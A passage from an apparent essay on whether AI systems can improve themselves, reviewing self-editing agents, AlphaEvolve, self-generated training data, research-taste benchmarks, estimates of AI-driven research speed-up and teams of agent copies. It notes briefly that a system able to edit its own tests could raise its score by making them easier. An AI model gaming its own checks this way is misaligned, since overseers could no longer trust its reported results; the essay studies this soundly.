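Most of the rise from 0 to 0.71 came from learning to answer in the right format, and perhaps 0.2 of it came from better judgement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, while a version that used the right format and accepted 99 percent of papers was correct 49 percent of the time. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either job, but Hyperagents didn't have to be adapted by hand. On Polyglot, Hyperagents went from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, a gain similar to the older system's, even though the older system was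 designed for coding.

The system's changes to its own improver are more interesting than the scores. It began to record how each version performed and to keep notes on what had worked, why, and what to combine next. It also added a check for lopsided answers, which flagged the version that was accepting nearly every paper. The system then corrected the fault, and accuracy rose to 63 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these habits were useful elsewhere by moving the evolved programs to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They let each improver change the grader, but not itself, for 50 iterations. The original improver typically made no progress and ended at 0, while the evolved improver reached 0.62 from the same starting grader. Combining the evolved task part with the original improver gave 0.10. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from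 the evolved improver, which is good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements and had not just accumulated better answers.

The evolved improver's early advantage did not last. In longer runs of 200 iterations, in which the improver could keep changing itself, the evolved version reached 0.64 and the original reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations in all these settings. The team thought this might be because the tasks and scoring were fixed.

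### How good does the model have to be?

STOP helped GPT-4 but hurt GPT-3.5, and the much more recent *FreeEvolve* (2026) found a similar divide. In *FreeEvolve*, the model runs the whole improvement campaign and decides what to try next, instead of following a fixed loop of proposing and testing. In one campaign, the model undid three edits that had lowered the score but kept a useful library that came with them. It also repeated a promising test to check that the gain was real, and ran a small experiment which showed that its own prompt, not the platform, was cutting answers short.

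This freedom helped only when the model running the campaign was capable enough. On τ³-bench, the agent averaged 33.3 percent on new tasks without the process, 32.2 percent when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the campaign, and 47.1 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it. The same model did the tasks each time. Haiku's result is too noisy to show that the freedom did any harm, but Haiku clearly did not produce the gain that Sonnet did.

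A model can design its own scaffold without a separate teacher. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), the same frozen Gemini model built the scaffold and worked inside it. It drew lessons about scaffold design from earlier attempts, and scored 18.7 points higher on average when it used them than when it built without them. It also scored 14.1 points higher than when lessons were given directly to the model doing the task.

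These results are fairly encouraging for a near-human system. Sonnet 4.6 could run a productive campaign even though it is well short of matching competent professionals across most intellectual tasks. So the threshold a model has to pass for this kind of improvement seems to be below the near-human level.

There are two reasons for caution. A near-human system could still be a careless experimenter, as Haiku seems to have been. Improvements may also be harder to find. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files, which was an obvious flaw to fix. A system whose builders had already made all the obvious improvements would need a better model to find the next one.

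### New ability, or better use of the old?

The most useful comparison is between an evolved scaffold and a good human-designed one that uses the same model. If people can already get the same result from the model, the agent has only matched their engineering.

Zhang and colleagues compared their best evolved agent on SWE-bench with OpenHands, the leading open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands solved 51 percent of the same 200 tasks, against 50 percent for the evolved agent. The search started from a very poor agent and found roughly what human engineers had already found, without an engineer writing the changes. Companies' private agents scored higher than both.

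Other comparisons favour the evolved agents. The Polyglot agent easily beat Aider, which people had developed for over a year while testing it on that benchmark. Hyperagents also started from a human-designed grader for Olympiad mathematics and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark by four percentage points, from 56.1 to 60.1 percent, mainly by making better use of the intermediate grades. This case most resembles the imagined system, because the builders had already done competent work and the machine found something they had missed.

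Some runs produced agents that outperformed good human-designed scaffolds, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent matched the best publicly verified human-designed scaffolds on its benchmark. None of these runs was shown to beat the best private scaffolds. Even beating those would be a modest kind of superhuman result, because the system would be better than people at getting good performance from a particular model but might still be worse than people at the work itself.

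Most of the gains look like better use of ability the model already had. A model that can write correct code but has to reproduce a whole file to change one line will often fail for reasons unrelated to its understanding of the problem. Fixing such tools can help a lot, as the jump from 19 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed, but the gains stop when no large obstacles are left. That would also explain the levelling off without assuming that the model's weights impose a ceiling.

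The robot experiment is the best candidate for something more. Hyperagents practised by writing reward functions for walking, then had to write one that would make a robot raise its torso as high as possible. The obvious function rewards height, which teaches the robot to stand up straight and stay there. Hyperagents almost always wrote functions that made the robot jump, even though it must briefly lose height by crouching first. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote functions that only made the robot stand. Both systems used the same frozen model, so the model must have been able to write a function for jumping, but it did so reliably only in the scaffold that Hyperagents had built.

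Repeated attempts can also look like learning. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) used frozen models to write and revise programs for robot arms. Revising the previous program beat writing a new one in all eight comparisons, but against the best of several new programs, revision won only five of eight. Most of revision's advantage came from having the old program to work from, and less came from feedback on how it had performed.

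Their accounts also show that reporting only the successes can make results look better than they were. The programs that worked on the first draft cost between $4 and $8 each to write. Including 13 failed campaigns raised the cost to $55 per finished program. Three of the seven tasks never yielded a program that met the standard, which allowed no safety stops.

### What people kept fixed

In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, people chose the tasks, wrote the tests and the rule for choosing parents, set the budget, and supplied the model. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports researcher Zitong Yang's view that people across the field still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. AIDE², a 2026 system, gives AI a larger role by having an outer agent rewrite the code of an inner research agent. According to Liu and colleagues,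 however, the outer agent stays fixed throughout the main run.

Keeping the tests fixed made sense because a system that can edit its own tests can raise its score by making them easier, and because runs with different tests are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues add that every real system has some part it cannot change, if only its hardware, and that theirs can change more of itself than earlier systems could.

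In a separate set of runs, Hyperagents started by choosing parent agents at random and could rewrite that selection rule. In every run it soon developed a version of a textbook method that balances promising options against neglected ones, then added its own refinements. The average score across the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's own rules and 0.532 with the human-written rule. The differences were not statistically significant, but they give no sign that the system had become better than its designers at choosing parents. The team suspected that the system's rules had become too complicated.

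*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) concluded that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The grading experiment is a partial exception in the laboratory, since the evolved improver did better than the original on a task new to both. But the test was short, and the original improver had started with a single line of instructions.

The model was the most important thing that people held fixed. The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't require a fixed model, because an agent that can write any program can write one that trains a model. Zhang and colleagues left that to future work, mainly because of the computing power that training would need.

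## Can such a system improve the parts themselves?

A system's power to improve its parts depends on its access as well as its skill. To produce a better language model, it would need to write a training program and have the computers, data and permission to run it.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) list five things an AI system might change about itself: its weights, its training data, its objective (the score that training tries to raise), its architecture (the layout of its neural network) and its code. Developers of leading models already routinely use models to write training examples and to judge other models' answers. Weston and Foerster considered AI that redesigns its own architecture or rewrites its own code to be still at a very early stage in 2025.

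### What access a system would need

Suppose the builders of the accounting system rent its language model from another company, sending text to that company's computers and getting text back. The system can rewrite every line of its planner, memory store and search tool. However good an engineer it is, though, it cannot retrain the language model, because the weights never leave the other company's computers.

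| Improvement | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| Faster or better code for its tools | The source code and a computer to test it on |
| A new small component, such as a program that sorts invoices | Examples with known answers and perhaps one AI chip |
| Better training data | A way to check the data, and someone who can train on it |
| Retraining its present model | The weights, or a retraining service from their owner, plus chips and permission |
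| A new central model | A very large computing budget, a great deal of data and permission to use both |

Permission can be an obstacle even where the technology isn't. Many providers forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model.

The builders could get around this by downloading a model with public weights and letting the system retrain it. Such models are usually weaker than the best rented ones, so the retraining would have to close that gap before it produced any overall gain. That would be hard for the central model but is realistic for a narrow job. A small model trained only to classify payments might well do it better and more cheaply than a large general one.

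A system inside a large AI company could have everything in the table. Most of the evidence comes from such companies.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. It works like this:

1. An engineer marks the parts of a program that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function, which runs any candidate program and returns its scores.
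2. The software picks one earlier program from a database to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to particular passages of code. The 2025 version used two models, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.
4. The software applies the changes and runs the evaluation function, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad candidates early.
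5. The new program and its scores go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar loop, but its agent edits itself. AlphaEvolve edits whatever program engineers supply, and Google's engineers supplied some that AlphaEvolve's own models depend on.

AlphaEvolve improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are half idle. AlphaEvolve's short formula packs jobs together better and recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

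Another was a kernel, a small program that performs one heavily used operation, in this case multiplying large matrices during the training of Gemini. The kernel splits each multiplication into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing block sizes made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule had, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken engineers months. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini, so it had sped up the training of its own successors.

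The 23 percent kernel speed-up cut total training time by only 1 percent, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 percent, and the system would have to improve something else to save more. A 1 percent saving also makes the next model cheaper to train without making it more capable. If Google used the saving to train the model for longer, probably nobody would notice the difference. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that one turn of this feedback loop takes months.

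AlphaEvolve is nevertheless a much better answer to the sceptic than an agent that repairs its own clumsy editing tool. The sceptic's second premise was that capable people had already worked to get the most out of the components. At Google they had. Experts wrote the old rules, and a company that spends so much on computing has every reason to get them right. A system running on Gemini 2.0, which was nowhere near human ability across most intellectual tasks, improved on their work anyway. (Not every result was as impressive. AlphaEvolve also found some unnecessary bits in the design of a chip, but the engineers' ordinary design software caught the same flaw independently.)

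People still chose the problems, wrote the evaluation functions and decided what to put into use. Specifying a problem well can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. Specifying the problem therefore takes up some of the effort that the system saves in solving it.

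A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers were regularly using the system to design the company's next AI chips. In two days, it had found better rules for what a cache, a small store of quickly available data, should discard. Similar work had previously taken people months. Outside customers had also begun using the system. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality, and did not need Gemini's weights to do so. Similarly, the accounting system could use a rented model to improve another model that its builders own.

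### Can a model write its own training data?

Faster code doesn't change a model's abilities. Changing them requires training, and the obvious source of training data for a system working alone is its own output. But training a model on its own answers would seem to add nothing new.

The system can avoid this problem by checking the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues describe a family of methods, beginning with STaR, in which a model generates worked solutions, a filter removes the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. Suppose the accounting model solves a certain kind of hard problem on 10 percent of attempts. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 percent. If a program can confirm that the accounts balance, it can pick out the correct solutions, and training on them should make the model succeed more often.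 The cycle can then repeat with problems that used to be too hard. The model gains information from the check about which of its answers were right.

The method fails if the model never solves a problem in 50 attempts, because it then has nothing to learn from. It also fails if the check is faulty. For example, if the check passes accounts that balance only because two errors cancel out, the model learns to make such pairs of errors.

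Some systems also write their own problems. Absolute Zero, which Liu and colleagues cite, generates reasoning tasks and runs code to verify the answers. This removes the need for human-written questions, but only in fields where running code can verify the answers.

Zitong Yang, the researcher who regards verification as the real gap, worked on a harder version of the problem in a Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026). Yang starts from three ways in which people limit today's models. Models learn inefficiently from small specialised collections of text, depend on a finite stock of human writing, and train by algorithms that human researchers have thought of. To address the second limit, Yang had a model learn how the documents in a fixed amount of human text relate to one another, then write new documents to go with them. Adding these to the training text improved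 the model's basic abilities.

Yang did this without using a more polished model as a teacher. Much artificial training data comes from a stronger model than the one being trained. Copying a stronger model can help a weak one catch up, but it can't improve the best model. Yang's method doesn't have this built-in limit, although a person designed it and decided when the model should use it. Yang calls the thesis "a small step".

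### Choosing experiments

To make a better model, researchers need code and data, but they also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. They call this skill research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it in *TasteVal*.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training text or training a small language model. The model under test described the experiments it wanted in words, another model wrote and ran the code, and the first model read the results and chose the next experiment. The model under test had 40 hours on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to work on the same problems with the same coding model and time limit. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments, and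 the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure compares how much computing time the model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. This puts a current model above competent professionals at one of the skills that a self-improving system needs most, but it is not quite superhuman, because the model was compared with the best of two or three good researchers rather than the best in the world.

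The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts has doubled about every 15 months throughout. So the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good result, and much less in how good the result eventually is.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles at once, designing the experiments and writing the code. Its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it had with the roles separate. Of the available evidence, this test is about the closest to one system doing AI research by itself, and Claude nearly matched the best expert. But the interval is wide, and people supplied the problem, the data and the scoring.

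### Is AI research already going faster?

If models are this good at parts of AI research, the companies that use them should be improving their models faster. To find out, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal records of test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

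The estimate, detailed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), comes from an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading of those figures, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

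*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation, the obvious rival explanation, did not account for the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Figures about code are harder to interpret. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including Claude at Anthropic, but research involves more than writing code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined what Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026 implies about the speed of its research. Suppose a team spends half of a project's time on coding and half on other work, such as reading results and deciding what to try, and each finding takes a fixed amount of both. If coding became instant, the team could produce at most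 twice as many findings. Its code output could also at most double, unless it wrote more code for each finding. It probably would, because when coding takes less time, more ideas are worth testing. A team could therefore produce several times as much code while its research sped up far less. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept the assumptions behind the analysis.

### Where the models are weaker

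All these successes involve a clear measure, such as a running time or a test score. The models seem to do worse without one.

TasteVal contains some evidence of this, despite its headline result. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and gave the models only a general description of the goal. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four problems, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the drops are what one would expect. Both models made their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

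The models also did too little to account for chance. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because the process includes random choices. The strongest experts measured this variation first, then ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The models are also not especially good at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the scores from earlier in the same runs, and asked what each experiment would score. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and because of chance variation, the average error can't fall below about 0.21. The models have closed about half of that gap. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by about October 2030.

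Choosing what to work on may be harder still, and TasteVal does not test it. Anthropic has a separate benchmark, TASTE, in which the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The answers are experienced researchers' preferences in 92 comparisons. Anthropic looked for cases on which people agree, but still estimates that human researchers match the answers only 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If experts disagree this often about which proposal is better, a system that has to judge its own ideas has no clear standard to learn from.

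### Do the models invent anything?

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, using another model with web access to search the literature. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings. "Composed" ones combine known components in a new way, "modified" ones change the structure of at least one component, and "invented" ones contain a component not found in the literature. None of the 540 was invented. A further search of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed ones, also found no inventions.

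This is weaker support for the view that AI can only recombine than it appears, because the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. People with 40 hours on one chip combine existing components well rather than inventing new ones, and the models now do the same thing faster. The models' more efficient runs relied mostly on composed submissions, and their least efficient runs mostly on tuned ones.

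So the recombination reply applies to making components as well as arranging them. A training method is an assembly of smaller parts, and a better one may not need any new parts. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress could slow if further gains require novel ideas. Occasional inventions may matter a great deal in AI research, and an experiment in which nobody invented anything can't show who would be better at inventing.

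### Why checking makes the difference

The successes and failures suggest that the systems do well when they can test an idea quickly and reliably. AlphaEvolve can time a kernel on a real chip as often as needed, and a program can confirm that accounts balance. Nobody has an equally quick test of whether a new training method will improve the next large model, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one.

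Suppose one proposal in 200 is a real improvement. If each test costs $1, a system with rather poor judgement can still find the good one by testing all 200 for $200. If each test costs $1 million, testing them all would cost $200 million, so the system must predict which few are worth testing, and the models are only moderately good at that.

Unreliable tests cause a different problem. Suppose a test always passes the real improvement but also passes 5 percent of the useless changes. About 10 of the 199 useless changes will pass, so a system that keeps every change that passes will keep about ten useless ones along with the real one. If it tests those eleven again independently, an average of about 0.5 useless changes will pass along with the real one, so about two in three of the remaining changes will be real. A system that skips this second test, as Fable 5.1 usually did, can be excellent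 at everything else and still make little progress.

The explanation also suggests that a near-human system could first improve the speed of its tools, the accuracy of a payment classifier, and training data in fields where answers are checkable. It should have less success with the model's general judgement, which is the component most worth improving but has no good test. Human researchers face the same expensive and unreliable tests, so the system would be no worse off than they are, but it would lose much of the advantage that a machine gets from being fast.

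### Who is doing the improving?

METR's estimate is for Anthropic, which has a large staff, enormous computing resources and some of the best models in the world. If Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, all of these contributed, and it would be a mistake to credit any one AI system. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time was useful only because Google's engineers were training Gemini anyway.

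Weston and Foerster think this is how it should be. They argue that people and AI have complementary skills, so working together will reach superintelligence sooner than leaving AI to improve itself. They also argue that it will be safer, because people can steer the work. They concede that AI will do a growing share of the work. That makes it hard to say when a company's models have begun to improve themselves, since the human share may shrink for years without reaching zero.

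The accounting system could speed up its tools, train a small model to classify payments and perhaps write useful training data, each for a few hundred dollars. A new central model would cost far more than it could afford, even if it had complete instructions for making one. Its best chance of a big improvement is probably to install a better model when its provider releases one, though the provider's people and machines would then have done most of the work.

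## Could many fast copies be superhuman together?

A system that can't afford to train a better model can still run more copies of the model it has. The accounting system's builders would only need to send more requests to the company that rents them the model, and pay for them. People can't copy themselves or speed up their own thinking, so the system has a means of improvement that its builders lack.

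### A thousand times faster

In 2007 Hall estimated what speed alone might achieve. If computers kept improving at their historical rate, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on equally expensive hardware would work a thousand times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in ten minutes, homework included, and write a well-researched book in two or three hours. A lifetime's intellectual output would take a couple of weeks. (Hall also has it reading a book in one second, which is too fast. At that rate, a book that takes a person eight hours would take about half a minute.)

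Hall distinguished how fast a mind works from what it can learn at all. A fast AI of average intelligence might simply get a lot of work done, while an equally fast one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might be able to improve itself.

Hall's examples are mostly reading and writing, which a faster computer speeds up directly. Much research also involves waiting for experiments. If a share p of the work goes N times faster and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is

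S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

Amdahl's law describes how much faster a project gets when only part of it is sped up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI. Suppose a researcher spends half of a two-year project thinking and half waiting for results. Thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and thinking a thousand times as fast makes it just under twice as fast. The limit is a factor of two, because the year of waiting remains however fast the researcher thinks. If waiting took up only a tenth of the time, the limit would be a factor of ten.

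A fast thinker could get around this in two ways. It could plan better and need fewer experiments. If it needed half as many, the two-year project could take six months. It could also run experiments side by side, if it had the equipment and no experiment depended on another's result. Genewein and colleagues expect waiting to hold back even purely digital researchers, because improving AI takes larger and larger experiments. They expect waiting to matter most in physical work, such as making chips.

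### A machine that works like science

Hall's main argument contrasts individual scientists with the scientific community. An individual has a limited memory, takes in new facts slowly, and eventually dies. Individuals also get stuck in their ways, but somebody else can try a different approach, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift against geological orthodoxy. The community has none of the individual's limits, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn in the long run. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, Hall argued, they can also build one that emulates the whole community, and that machine could learn without limit too.

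The Foresight Institute's essay *Singularity, part 5* develops the same idea. It distinguishes two things that people call intelligence, an individual's IQ and the knowledge and sophistication of science. IQ stays fairly stable over a person's life. Science has advanced enormously since Galileo's time, although scientists' average IQ has probably not risen and may have fallen as the profession grew. A community of AIs could therefore become far more capable without any member becoming smarter.

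Hall did not think this would happen quickly. Self-improvement could continue without limit only after there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. In 2007 Hall thought that only the world's ten or so best supercomputers could run even one human-level AI. Computing power is now much less of an obstacle, since companies run thousands of AI agents at once. The AIs would still need research ability, which a near-human system would have if it matched competent scientists.

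The weak point is the step from a human-level machine to one that emulates science. Wegener helped geology by disagreeing with other geologists. A thousand copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so they may be more like one geologist with a lot of time than a whole profession.

### How copies could work together

Genewein and colleagues treat collectives as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Their basic idea is that a group can split a problem that is too big for any one member, give each part to a member suited to it, and combine the results, as a research institute does. The group might be something like a fully automated company, or arise without a designer as AI agents buy and sell services.

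Besides being easy to copy, AI agents would have other advantages over human employees. Agents with the same design can share what they learn directly, even by averaging the changes that learning makes to their weights, though frozen models can share only notes and tools. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee. A company could also run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by pausing other computing work.

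Genewein and colleagues think human groups outperform individuals mainly for two reasons: many people can work in parallel, and specialists can do things together that a uniform group can't. Copies can also work in parallel. The paper's authors consider it an open question whether identical copies with different instructions can also provide the benefits of specialisation. They say specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, and that most of the gains come from parallel work.

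### When ten thousand do the work of a hundred

Extra workers rarely add as much as the first, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time keeping one another informed. Ten people form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, and 10,000 people form about 50 million.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical model of AI populations, treats the useful work of N agents as proportional to N^α. For simplicity it sets α to 1, so twice as many agents do twice as much work. But if α is one half, output grows with the square root of the number of agents, and 10,000 copies do only 100 times the work of one. A single copy running 100 times as fast would do as much as those 10,000 until it had to wait for an experiment.

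Nobody knows the right value of α for AI research. *Avalon-M1* (2026) fitted such curves to organisations of AI agents and found that code output grew less than proportionally with the number of agents, while public messages grew more than proportionally. *Ecology of AI Agents* cites another experiment, on reproducing software, in which the pass rate rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. Going from 32 agents to 1,024 would then raise the pass rate only as much as going from one to 32.

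Human organisations have the same problem, however. If output grows with the square root of numbers for both people and copies, 10,000 copies still match 10,000 equally able people. More copies could pull ahead, but it would take a million of them to do ten times as much.

### Experiments with teams of agents

A team of five agents usually does about five times as much computing as one agent, so a higher score may only mean that the team had more attempts. The better studies give the team and the single agent the same amount of computing.

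*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, a coordinator directed the other agents. In the second, the agents debated as equals, and the third combined these two methods. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers.

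| Task | One agent's score | Change with best kind of team | Change with worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score and average roughly zero across all the tasks and teams. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. The planning task was to craft objects in the game Minecraft, where a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns. Teams had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. This left them less of their budget for crafting.

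Coordination overhead also grew quickly. In a curve fitted to the averages for each kind of team, going from two agents to four multiplied the number of turns by about 2.8. When Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and did worse with more.

They also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent scored above about 45 percent, and *Avalon-M1* likewise reports that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger. A near-human system would score well on most tasks, so a team of copies may add little on those. But the score depends on the test, and a stronger agent can move on to harder problems, where its score may be low again and a team may have more to add.

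Comparing a team of agents with a single attempt by one agent can be misleading, because the team gets more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single agent also got several attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5 percent of the time. A majority vote among five agents that never communicated was right 74.7 percent of the time and took less computation than the debate.

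There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares an agent that has the full context C of a problem with a team whose members pass on messages M derived from C. If Y is the right answer and I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

A summary can't contain more evidence than the documents it summarises, so a team working from summaries can't do better than a single reader who makes perfect use of the full documents. Real models lose track of long documents, though, so a team could still do better than a single model. A team could also have an advantage when each member has information that the others lack.

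### Do identical copies gain anything?

In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team of nine agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three proposed experiments and six carried them out. The agents criticised one another's proposals, kept a shared list of failures, and regrouped when progress stalled. One task was to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. Gao and colleagues compared the team with Autoresearch, a single agent that also ran on Sonnet 4.6. They matched the number of experiments but not the amount of thinking, so the team used more text.

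The team needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took the single agent 65. But after 83 experiments, the single agent did as well as the team had done after 71, so at this stage the team was faster but not better. Then both started from the team's improved program. The team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments. The single agent found none in 100, and never proposed the change that gave the team its first success.

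This is the best evidence here that copies of one model can achieve together what one copy can't, but the result depended on how the copies worked together. When Gao and colleagues isolated six agents from one another, five of them rediscovered the same first improvement, and about a third of the experiments were duplicates. The six isolated agents ran 50 experiments in total and did worse than the single agent did with the same number.

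Bigger teams were not reliably better either. Gao and colleagues tried 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, and the team of 14 never came first. In one task, which was to predict how strongly variants of a coronavirus protein bind to human cells, two agents scored 0.874 (1 is perfect), fourteen scored 0.506, and the single agent scored 0.593. Most of these results come from one run each, so the exact figures mean little, but they give no sign that adding agents reliably improves performance.

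*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) suggests how to use a larger number of copies. It divided 100 copies of a small public model, Qwen3.8-27B, into teams of various sizes and counted the best result from any team. Medium-sized teams beat both 100 separate agents and a single team of 100. Separate agents made most of their gain with the first 20 copies, while teams of ten kept improving past that point. For the same money, these teams overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model. Many copies of a weaker model can therefore outdo a stronger one, at least on tasks with a score that identifies the best attempt.

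Some variety among the agents seems to help. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) estimates how many independent sources of evidence a group of agents is equivalent to. On one reasoning test, a voting group equivalent to about 1.2 sources was right 81.3 percent of the time, and one equivalent to about 1.5 was right 87.5 percent of the time. Checking also helps. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs, and their scores were more closely related to how thoroughly they checked their work against the original than to how many agents there were.

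OpenAI used a much larger group, of roughly ten thousand agents that could message one another, to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Avalon-M1*, researchers chose which version of the problem each group received and carried insights between groups, and nobody tried a single agent for comparison. We therefore can't tell from this result how much the number of agents contributed. We also can't tell whether agents with near-human mathematical ability could have done the same, because each of these agents may already have been better than that.

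### Ten thousand more scientists

Adding one machine as skilled as a human researcher to a field of 10,000 researchers would save only hours of a ten-year project. Adding 10,000 copies would cut the project to five years if progress is proportional to the total number of researchers, human and machine, or to about seven years if progress grows with the square root of that number. With a million copies, it would take 36 days in the first case and about a year in the second. If five of the ten years went on experiments that nobody could speed up or run side by side, even a million copies would need more than five years.

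Copying largely answers the "one more scientist" argument, which depends on there being few machines. Every copy needs computing power, and many would also need equipment for experiments. But having a model design AI experiments already costs much less than hiring an expert, so the cost of running the models is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Waiting and duplicated work are more serious obstacles, and could easily reduce a hundredfold speed-up to a twofold or threefold one.

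### Would the collective count as superhuman?

Suppose a million copies of a near-human system design drugs faster and better than any pharmaceutical company, though no copy is a better chemist than a good professional. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. That seems right, because we judge the accounting system by what it does with all its tools, and it would be odd to judge the drug-designing system while ignoring most of its copies.

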